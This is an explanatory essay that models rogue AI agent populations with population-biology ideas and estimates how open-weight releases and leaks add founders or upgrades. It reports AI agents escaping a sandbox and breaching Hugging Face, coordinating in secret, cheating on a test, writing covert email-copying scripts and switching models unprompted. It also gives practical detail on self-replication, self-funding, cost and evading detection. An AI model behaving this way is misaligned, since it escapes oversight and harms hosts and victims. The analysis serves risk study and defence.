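# New model leaks and open-weight releases as migration into rogue AI populations

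## Rogue AI populations, their suppression, and the idea of migration

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly documented one that sustains itself, though agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' servers. Researchers have begun to ask how such a population would grow and how well defenders could suppress it. The answers depend partly on what population biologists call migration, the arrival of new members from outside. New agents can join each time a company publishes a capable new model or has one stolen.

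An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model useful. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Others keep the weights on their own servers, but these can still leak if someone steals them or makes them public without the owner's consent. Weights alone only turn an input into an output. An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so that it can send email, rent a server or write and run a program.

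A rogue agent is a running AI system that acts, and can copy itself, outside any responsible person's control. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues. The definition here does not depend on motive, however, so it covers an agent that someone launched to earn money and then lost track of, as well as one that escaped from a test.

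### How such a population would evolve

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a coding agent that is allowed to split a large task among copies of itself. A new copy starts with the instructions and notes of the agent that made it, and it may edit both. A few copies might then start launching others outside the authorised environment. Each of these is a founder, meaning a rogue agent that did not come from a member of the existing rogue population. A founder and all its descendants form a lineage.

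Lineages can differ in ways that their members pass on. One agent's notes might include the habit of spreading its accounts over several cloud providers, while another agent keeps everything with one. If that provider closes the account, the second lineage ends and the first goes on copying its notes. Copying, inherited differences and unequal survival are enough for Darwinian evolution to make a trait more common over generations, even if nobody plans it, including the agents. As Cadotte points out, proving that this is happening requires evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants, as well as evidence of copying.

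In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) writes that DNA mutations are small and random, whereas an AI designed by another AI may have little in common with its parent after a single generation.

### The replication number, suppression and elimination

Whether a rogue population grows depends on its replication number, R, the average number of successors that one rogue agent leaves in the next generation. A generation is roughly the time from an agent's start to the start of its copies. Copying raises R, and removals by cloud providers or security teams lower it. If R stays constant, a population of N agents becomes N × Rⁿ after n generations. After ten generations, a thousand agents grow to about 6,200 if R is 1.2 and shrink to about 107 if R is 0.8. At 0.8, fewer than one remains on average after 31 generations.

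A single founder has an expected Rⁿ living descendants after n generations. The probability that any remain is at most Rⁿ, because the expected value of a count is never smaller than the probability that the count is at least one. When R is below one, both this number and the probability fall towards zero. Cadotte uses this reasoning to show that each such lineage eventually dies out.

The result holds only for the conditions under which R was measured. Cadotte constructs two lineages that each decline alone but grow without bound together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction. Changing the defences can also backfire. Suppose there are two types of agent, A and B. Under one set of controls, every A leaves two Bs and every B leaves nothing. Under a second set, every B leaves two As and every A leaves nothing. Either set on its own ends the population within two generations,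 so both would appear to work if tested separately. But if the defender alternates them, starting with the first, a population that begins as type A doubles every generation.

Suppression means keeping a population small without bringing it to zero, and elimination means bringing it to zero and keeping it there. A population with R below one and no arrivals will eventually reach zero. If a population instead stays small for years, R may be hovering around one because defenders pursue the agents harder when there are many and cannot find the last few. Or new founders may keep replacing the agents that defenders remove. These two cases require different remedies, but counting the agents is not enough to tell them apart.

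Eliminating a rogue AI population is better than suppressing it, but attempts at elimination in biology have a poor record. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

### Why defenders might settle for a small population

A small population does less damage, and it should also adapt more slowly. Selection can only favour variants that exist, and the number of new heritable variants per generation (the mutation supply) grows with the number of agents that copy themselves. Suppose one copy in 10,000 carries a change that helps it evade some method of detection. A population of a million would produce about a hundred such copies per generation, and a population of a thousand about one every ten generations. Some of these copies would disappear by chance before they could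 multiply. On this view, suppression slows adaptation enough that defenders can change their methods faster than the agents can find ways round them.

The argument that small populations adapt slowly assumes that they depend on chance variation, and AI agents may not. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how three kinds of population adapt after their environment changes. In the first, behaviour is fixed at birth and only natural selection changes the mix, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. In the second, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation no longer depends on rare variants. In the third, agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, and this population adapts fastest if learning works well enough. The model is simple (each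 individual chooses between two actions in an environment with two states), and nobody has fitted it to real agents. Still, it shows where the argument is weak, because an agent that can work out why its last server account closed, and edit its own instructions accordingly, does not need a large population to adapt.

Such an agent can improve itself only in limited ways. Better notes and a better harness don't change its weights, and training a much stronger model takes far more computing power than a small, hunted population is likely to have. For a large jump in ability, the agents would depend on someone else training a stronger model.

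### Migration

In biology, gene flow is the movement of heritable variants from one population into another, usually with migrants that breed with the residents. An isolated group of insects on one farm might go many years without a mutation that protects it from a pesticide, but a resistant migrant can bring that mutation in a single season. Migrants from untreated fields can also dilute the resistance of the local insects.

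New model weights could act as migrants. Someone can use them to start a new rogue agent, or founder, and the inflow, F, is the number of founders that join per generation. An existing rogue agent can also upgrade, switching to the new weights while keeping its memory, goals and accounts. Upgrading is less like migration than like bacteria taking up resistance genes that evolved in quite different lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes this comparison for AI systems that might find and incorporate the code they need to survive.

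The comparison with insects understates one difference. AI companies improve their models at a pace that does not depend on the size of the rogue population. Defenders who cut a population from a million agents to a thousand also cut its mutation supply a thousandfold, but they do not make the next release any less capable. Epidemiology gives some reason to doubt that keeping a population small still protects defenders when the important variants arrive from outside. Cadotte cites work on pathogens that spread poorly in a new host and still emerge there, because repeated transmission from another species gives them repeated chances to evolve. How far the same holds for AI agents depends on how often new weights arrive, how many founders come with them, and how much better the new weights are than those already in circulation.

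### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) quantifies such arrivals in a fictional alternative to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario of fast AI progress. In this scenario, a company develops the first model capable of copying itself over the cloud in early 2026, and about six months later a sufficiently capable model becomes open source. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it deliberately with instructions and some cryptocurrency to pay for its first servers. By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue agents are running. Of these, 70% pursue income, much of it for the people who launched them, 20% conduct cyberwarfare with state resources, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% have destructive ones.

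Governments in the story choose to suppress the agents because removing every one would mean shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. They hunt the most harmful agents first, while the total number keeps rising.

In February 2027 China steals a better model, Agent-2, from the fictional American company OpenBrain, and the American government responds by authorising Agent-2 for autonomous operations. Some instances rent computing power from commercial providers. Someone at one provider notices the unusual workload, copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people persuade instances to hand over their own weights. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2, and it has replaced most of the older rogue agents. The count of rogue agents for early 2027 is about one million.

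Some of that tenfold rise would have happened without Agent-2, because Ånestrand's population was still growing in November 2026, so the figure is not an estimate of what a leak adds. He also leaves open how the replacement happens. The older agents might upgrade to the stolen weights, or they might lose their servers and income to new founders. The difference matters because, if they upgrade, the old population's accounts, contacts and hiding places carry over to the new one.

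Two of the story's dates have now passed, and no public evidence shows a first wave of rogue agents in mid-2026 or anything near 100,000 of them in November. The theft of Agent-2, set in February 2027, is still ahead. The story is a scenario, and it is useful here because it describes how an open release could start a rogue population and a leak could renew it.

### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, contributors to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) disagreed about how close the world is to such a population. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. According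 to the summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be central and complete.

Boudry answered with a commentary titled "Domesticated, not feral". He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that evolution makes AI dangerous only under certain conditions. They see a grave danger if very capable AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, but they think that companies and customers currently select for obedience. Much of the disagreement concerns open weights. Müller and his co-authors object that this view assumes central control, whereas open weights are easy to copy and many users, hobbyists and competitors shape what survives. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties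 and dog breeds without a central programme, and their different tastes pulled the lineages in different directions.

This is a fair answer as long as somebody is choosing. It does not cover an agent whose owner starts it, gives it money and walks away, because its survival then depends on servers, income and pursuers. Boudry expects AI systems to go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He also accepts the biologists' warning that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, so feral systems would be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a permanent winner.

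The example of computer viruses is less reassuring for defenders than it looks. In Boudry's account, a hacker designs a new virus and the defenders then catch up. New variants therefore come from outside the existing virus population, and decades of successful defence have not stopped them from arriving.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that appeals to precaution have done net harm before, for instance when used against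 nuclear energy. He remains unconvinced that the danger is near, but endorses their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A letter by Rana and Singh (2026), *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raises a practical difficulty for both sides, because regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystem until someone defines it as a measurable threshold.

Boudry's best argument is that selfish drives would take thousands of generations of blind selection to develop, and today's models have spent their whole history under human selection. Migration weakens this argument for capability, since new weights bring the skills of a frontier laboratory without any evolution in the wild. But it may strengthen the argument for temperament, since a newly released model also brings the obedience that its developer trained into it, at least until someone removes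 that obedience.

### What had happened by December 2026

The largest known incident began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* retells the company's account, in which the agents found a way to communicate through an internal software service and exploited a flaw in it to get online. They then collected exposed passwords of users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an unreleased research prototype drove most of the activity, and the agents ran code on dozens of servers. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July.

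METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated jointly and, according to AND Magazine, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR also found that 1,206 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

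Hundreds of agents thus acted together for days without their developer's knowledge. This was a loss of control, but not a rogue population. The figures count participants and messages in one episode. They show no founders whose descendants kept running elsewhere, so R cannot be estimated from them. Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Using the Hugging Face attack as his main example, he wrote in October that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of containment, while full escape remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

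Later reports fit this description. In September Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* described how thousands of agents, which researchers believe to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds consisted of only a few posts and many lack independent confirmation. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic that month, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on speculation that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK attributes the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation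 of a router.

The lack of a documented population is weaker evidence than it might seem. The volunteers could read what agents had posted on public pages but could not tell who was running the agents, and Axios notes that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A few hundred agents that paid their server bills and posted nothing would be harder to find. Even so, 100,000 agents earning money by partly illegal means, as in the scenario for November 2026, would probably have left victims and invoices behind. In a September essay that IBTimes UK quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. That window starts in March 2027.

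## How new model weights enter a rogue population

A new model can add to a rogue population's numbers or abilities in three ways. A person, or an AI system escaping from its developer, can use the new weights to start a new rogue agent, called a founder. A rogue agent that is already running can upgrade to the new weights. Some of the new model's ability can also pass to agents that keep their old weights. These routes roughly match migration, horizontal gene transfer (the uptake of genes from an unrelated organism) and recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes), respectively. A founder adds one agent to the population, while an upgrade adds none but may raise the agent's replication number, R.

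### Starting a founder

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post of March 2026, describes how little it takes to copy an agent. In its harmless example, Alice tells her agent BobClaw, which runs on the popular open-source harness OpenClaw, to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw from its public repository, copies over its own personality files and starts the new instance. If Alice then loses track of the copy and it finds a way to pay for its server, no responsible person controls it any longer, and it can be counted as a founder of a rogue population.

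Some people would do this on purpose. The same post mentions a recipient of a Thiel fellowship, a grant for young entrepreneurs, who wants to create and release self-replicating agents. Cadotte treats deliberate release as a separate threat scenario because the original developer's safeguards no longer apply to the agents. Hosting companies and networks then determine which agents have a chance to copy themselves.

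An escaping AI system has a harder task. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, smuggling out model weights, copying onto new hardware and staying there. AISI found that the best models of that time did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. An open-weight release removes the need to smuggle out weights, since they are already public. An escaping agent can also leave its own weights behind and use another model's public weights to start a founder.

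A founder gets its abilities and trained habits from the model's developer, and its goal and harness from whoever launches it. It inherits nothing from the existing rogue population, so it has no notes on which providers close accounts quickly or which kinds of income last. Defenders have more chances to stop a founder than an established agent, because a founder needs hardware, accounts and money at once and has no experience getting them.

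### Upgrading an agent that is already running

In Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a set of text files defines how each agent behaves. The agent starts every session by reading the file that holds its personality and values. It also installs tools, fixes bugs and writes down what it learns. The files, tools, fixes and notes are all stored outside the weights and can survive a change of model.

It can be easy for an agent to change the model it runs on. In *This AI Agent Just Upgraded Itself to Claude Opus 4.6*, Abyzov recounts giving his OpenClaw agent a single instruction to upgrade itself. The agent found the file that lists the available models, added the new one, made it the default and restarted. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing lab Irregular has seen agents switch models unprompted. Neither case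 involved a rogue agent, and the first is one user's own account.

Abyzov's agent also never held the new weights, because it sent its requests to a model on a company's servers, as most OpenClaw agents did at the time. The company could have cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such an agent can switch to another provider, but in March 2026 only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long periods, so a few companies could still have blocked it. Open weights remove that obstacle once they are good enough, and by the autumn they had come closer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims its open model Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though Moonshot concedes that the model trails the best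 closed models overall.

An agent that upgrades to a new model already has accounts and income, so fewer things can stop it. The new model may be too large for the agent's server, or it may refuse to continue the agent's work. For example, an agent whose notes record months of fraud may stop working or report itself once it runs on a model trained to refuse fraud.

Unlike horizontal gene transfer, an upgrade replaces most of the agent's data. A bacterium that takes up a resistance gene adds a small piece of DNA to a large genome that otherwise stays the same. An upgraded agent keeps its own small files but runs on new model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up about a terabyte,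 or 20 million times as much. Whether the agent that restarts after an upgrade is still the same one is therefore an open question.

### Whether the model or the persona replicates

Writers on AI safety forums disagree about whether the part of an agent that replicates is the model or the persona and memory that run on it. For example, the leak of Agent-2 in Ånestrand's scenario displaced the old rogue population if the model is what replicates, but made that population more capable if the persona and memory are.

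*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that an agent can replicate by copying only its small files, because it can call a model over the internet and download the harness again at any time. One commenter objected to the word "personality", since an OpenClaw agent is a whole system of code, memory, prompts and model, and suggested that weights, characters, single conversations and whole systems can each replicate differently. Another noted that some models, such as Claude, play only a narrow range of characters whatever the prompt, so part of any persona is in the weights.

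*persona self replication experiment* (April 2026) tested how well a persona survives transfer to new model weights. It started from an "awakened" persona, a prompt from Reddit that tells the model it is becoming something more than a simulation. The experimenters first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) until it readily adopted this persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve, and the two models generated 50 conversations to match. The experimenters used these conversations to fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4o and a quite different model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

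Two tests measured the result. In the first, each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2 without seeing the persona's prompt. Its score was its rating of the awakened identity minus the average of its other six ratings. GPT-4o scored −1.08 before retraining and +1.38 after, while Llama rose only from +0.25 to +0.42. In the second test, the original persona read pairs of answers, one its own and one from a copy that had the persona's prompt, and had to pick its own. It was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o copy and 52% against the Llama copy, but with 50 trials neither figure differs reliably from guessing.

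The experimenters conclude that a persona can move between models with reasonable fidelity, but their second test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When the persona had to choose between its own answer and one from an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt, it picked its own only 22% of the time, usually mistaking the other model's answer for its own. Much of what the test detected was therefore a style that the prompt alone could produce. The persona also had help copying itself, and neither test measured whether a moved persona would keep pursuing a goal such as earning money or avoiding removal, which matters more for a rogue population than how it talks.

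The post also describes how similar personas died out earlier. In 2025 they spread by persuading GPT-4o users to post prompts that would start them elsewhere. OpenAI trained its models against them, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and then withdrew GPT-4o from its chat service. Users who tried to move their favourite personas to other models mostly found that the personas changed. The post argues that the suppression worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and the hardware, was willing to train against the personas, and no other developer offered them a refuge. When weights are open, the developer no longer controls them or the hardware they run on.

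A dispute from October 2026 concerns the same question. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with small models that could spread across household devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This objection is strong if replication means that a model copies itself, but weaker if what replicates is an agent that can use any model it can access. Even so, a population that depends on a model running elsewhere has a central point at which defenders can stop it.

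It seems best to track a population by its agents' memory and accounts, which link each agent to its parent and hold the habits that help it avoid removal. The weights can then count as a trait that an agent can replace without leaving its lineage. Under this rule, Agent-2's takeover was an upgrade wherever it received an old agent's notes and accounts. Everywhere else, the Agent-2 copies founded new lineages.

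### Passing on part of a model's ability

Rogue agents can also gain from a new model without running it themselves. One method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An agent can distil from a closed model that nobody has leaked, as long as it can keep sending requests. The Llama experiment did this on a small scale, with 50 conversations that contained GPT-4o's answers. The transfer was weak, partly because Llama does not naturally write as GPT-4o does. That experiment tried to transfer a personality, and distilling a skill such as hacking would need far more examples and computing power. The company that runs the closed model can interrupt the process if it notices an unusual stream of requests.

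Add-on weights are a small set of extra numbers that adjust an existing model. Once somebody has trained a set, other agents can use it without repeating the training, but only if they run the base model it was made for.

A better harness can improve an agent without any training. *DarwinX* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, leaves a model's weights fixed and evolves the harness around it, keeping variants that do well and merging improvements from separate lineages. The researchers also applied a harness evolved on one set of tasks to others without further adjustment. In *The View from Nowhere* (2026), an agent revises its own design by looking at successes, failures and past changes across a population of variants. The paper builds on earlier work in which a few selected parents share their task records and modifications. Researchers controlled all of this work and chose the tests used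 to measure progress.

Plain notes can help too. In Anthropic's experiments, a model with nine billion parameters tried to set itself up on unfamiliar devices. Its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next, *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz) reports. Lo and Zhao call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. If an agent running a strong new model writes better notes, agents on older models may benefit from them.

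The term "recombination" fits well when two rogue lineages merge their harnesses, because both harnesses were already in the population. It fits less well when an improvement comes from a frontier model's outputs or a public repository, because the improvement is new to the population. Defenders can do little to stop agents from exchanging harnesses, which are ordinary text and code that agents could share through any public website.

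### Where the comparison with migration breaks down

Downloading a model leaves the original in place, whereas a migrating insect leaves its old field. Founders therefore never use up their source, and a model released two years ago can still supply new ones. The number of founders depends on how many people want to start one and can afford to.

A new model becomes available everywhere at once, whereas migrating insects reach the nearest fields first, which gives farmers further away some warning. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) could download its weights again from a public hub instead of carrying them along. Large parts of a rogue population could therefore upgrade in the same few weeks, and defenders would have no region to protect in advance. However, defenders can also use the new model on the day it is released. CBS News reports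 that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack because closed models had blocked its attempts at reverse engineering.

People and agents choose which models they download, whereas insects do not choose the genes they carry into a field. An agent that finds a new model worse than its old one can switch back, so dilution by poorly adapted migrants slows adaptation much less than it does in insects. The choice is imperfect because benchmarks measure skills like programming rather than survival on rented servers. Choice may also make the population more uniform. If most agents pick the same popular model, a defender who learns to recognise its behaviour could find many of them.

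The main difference from insect migration is that published weights do nothing until someone or something runs them, whereas a migrating insect is already alive and feeding itself. Almost everyone who runs the weights has an ordinary purpose and keeps control of the result, so download counts are a poor measure of the inflow, F.

### Hardware and its cost

The memory needed to run a released model is often the largest obstacle to it becoming a founder. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K2 series, among the largest open models, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 2,000 gigabytes. Users often compress weights to four bits per parameter, which loses some quality but cuts both figures to a quarter. The table assumes data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each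 and, for illustration, a rent of $3 per card per hour.

| | 30 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits | 60 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 15 GB | 500 GB |
| Cards needed at 16 bits | 1 | 25 |
| Cards needed at 4 bits | 1 | 7 |
| Monthly rent at 4 bits | about $2,200 | about $15,300 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. At four bits, the smaller model would fit on a good gaming card, which would cost much less than the table suggests. *The Next Ecology*, a forum essay written after the July attack, says that running a frontier model takes "something like a million dollar GPU cluster". Renting avoids that expense but still requires a steady income of thousands of dollars a month. The essay regards Kimi K3 as the first open model capable enough to pose this kind of threat, and cost as the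 remaining barrier.

Several agents can share one model running on one set of rented GPUs, which lowers the rent for each agent. But all of them stop if the provider closes the account.

Cheap devices offer another way round the barrier. Anthropic's researchers split Google's Gemma 4 model, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes with one to four gigabytes of memory each. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) gives a price of $55 a box, or $825 for the set. The model ran very slowly on them. According to volny.centrum.cz, the smaller of two models took 28 to 51 hours to prepare such devices to run, and the larger took 71 to 150. Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet of similar devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have at most the computing power of some 40 H100s, a common type of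 data-centre card, or one card for about 3,300 copies.

So a very large number of rogue agents could have little capacity to act. Splitting a model across machines also makes it fragile, since it stops if one machine goes offline and no other holds the same part. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, said the splitting was one reason he found "self-replicating" something of a misnomer. He also called it an open question whether such models would have the consequences Anthropic describes.

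### Refusals, money and detection

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove this training. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a term used for versions without refusals and found more than 8,000 models. That count includes many variants of the same few models and does not measure how many run as agents. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. Mindgard also got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6 in a week, without changing its weights. The model then set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions.

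Refusal training, even if intact, might not stop a founder. A model that would refuse to help build a weapon may have no reason to refuse an instruction to earn money and keep a server running, because the instruction sounds harmless. The training is more likely to matter later, when the agent needs a false identity or someone else's password.

Every founder needs somewhere to run and, eventually, money. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists free cloud services that could host a small agent, and notes that some users leave a credit card number or a logged-in payment account within the agent's reach. The agent could then take online jobs, issue cryptocurrency tokens, ask for donations or run scams. Many early experiments with self-funding agents failed, though some succeeded. A commenter on the post described how an agent might spread its risk. One ether (a unit of cryptocurrency) would buy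 about 500 million tokens (word fragments) of model use. An agent could give it all to one copy, or split it among 100 copies so that each had five million tokens in which to start earning. If a thief then emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 could carry on.

Spreading onto other people's devices avoids paying to rent computers, but it requires a way in. UA.News points out that a worm still needs access, permissions, computing power and a connection, and that an AI model does not remove these needs where the owner has fixed the known weaknesses.

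How an agent can be detected depends on where its model runs. An agent that calls a company's model needs almost no hardware and looks like any other small web application to its hosting provider, but the company can examine its requests and cut it off. An agent with its own copy of the weights avoids that scrutiny, but it has to rent graphics cards or hijack many devices, and both leave traces. A new open model that is both capable and small would let an agent avoid the company's scrutiny without needing so much hardware.

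The inflow depends on all these filters together. Nobody has measured their rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people try to launch an unsupervised agent in each generation. If 30% can afford the hardware, 80% of those get past the refusals, 25% of the remainder secure accounts and an income, and half of the rest avoid early detection, F is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 30 founders per generation. In practice the filters overlap, since a person with money can pay for both hardware and accounts. A new release could raise the inflow without being more capable than the last one. If it needed so much less memory that 60% of people could afford to run it, and the other rates stayed the same, F would double to 60.

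## How often new weights are released or stolen

A new model can add to a rogue population only once somebody outside the developer's control has its weights. Developers publish the weights of many models, and anyone can date and count those releases. Leaks are harder to count because people who take weights often keep quiet about it.

### The open-weight releases of 2026

The table lists some of the year's more prominent open-weight models. Most dates up to April come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most of those from late August and early September come from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models. The details of Mistral Small 4 come from US Content Hub, which cites Mistral's news page. "Unrestricted" and "restricted" are Epoch AI's labels. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that allow almost any use.

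| Date (2026) | Model and developer | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | about 1 trillion | unrestricted |
| 11 February | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | — | unrestricted |
| 16 March | Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 April | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | restricted |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | — | — |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | about 1 trillion | unrestricted |
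| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | — | unrestricted |
| mid-June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | — | — |
| late July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | probably 2.78 trillion | — |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | — | — |
| 26 August | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | MIT |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 125 billion | Qwen Community License |
| 28 August | Hy4 preview (Tencent) | 770 billion | Apache 2.0 |
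| 31 August | DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp (DeepSeek) | 304 billion | MIT |
| 4 September | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | — | Z.ai's own |
| 4 September | K2-Horizon (IFM) | 375 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | about 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |

Licences make little difference to a rogue agent, which can download the weights and ignore the terms. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and earns more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. That may reduce the number of companies offering the model as a service.

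These models came out on 15 different dates. If GLM-5.2 appeared on 16 June and Kimi K3's weights on 31 July, the median interval between dates is 14 days. It rises only to 15 or 16 days without the releases of 28 and 31 August, which fall in a fortnight that Interconnects covers in unusual detail. The true interval is probably shorter, because the table omits several large models. For example, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, mentions Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion parameters), Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (952 billion), and new models from Xiaomi and MiniMax.

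A complete list of new releases would be of no use. Hugging Face's public model collections grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 a day, according to a Hugging Face report summarised in the same article. Many are compressed or adjusted copies of existing models. Users have downloaded 85.6% of the models fewer than 200 times each, while 1.5% of the collections account for 99.2% of all downloads.

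### Releases that set a record

A rogue population responds to the release interval, S, which is the time between new models good enough to matter to it. An agent that already runs one of the best open models gains little from a weaker one that appears two weeks later. Counting only the releases that set a new open-weight record therefore gives a better estimate of S than counting all releases.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three open models set records on it between 1 January and 28 May: Kimi K2.5 with 148.2 points, GLM-5.1 with 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 with 151.6. The gaps between them were 70 and 13 days, a median of about six weeks, though that median is based on only two gaps. Over the full 148 days, the average was one record about every seven weeks.

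Each record beat the last by less than two points, and the uncertainty in the scores is much larger. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.5, for instance, runs from 145 to about 155. One or two of these records may therefore be due to chance, and the time between real improvements may be longer than seven weeks.

Later leaders on other tests were released at a similar pace. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open model when it came out in June. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and by October GLM-5.3, released in early September, ranked first on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills. The three releases were five to seven weeks apart, although no single test covered all three models.

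A model that sets a record for general ability does not always have the skills a rogue agent needs. Moonshot says it reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By Moonshot's own figures, the released model solved 81% of the problems on one test of hacking skills, compared with 90.5% for the version without this restriction, which suggests that most of the ability survived. Someone with the weights could also try to train the rest back in.

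The largest models may also be too expensive for most would-be founders to run. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 18 data-centre cards. At the rent assumed earlier, those cards would cost about $39,400 a month, more than twice as much as for a model with a trillion parameters.

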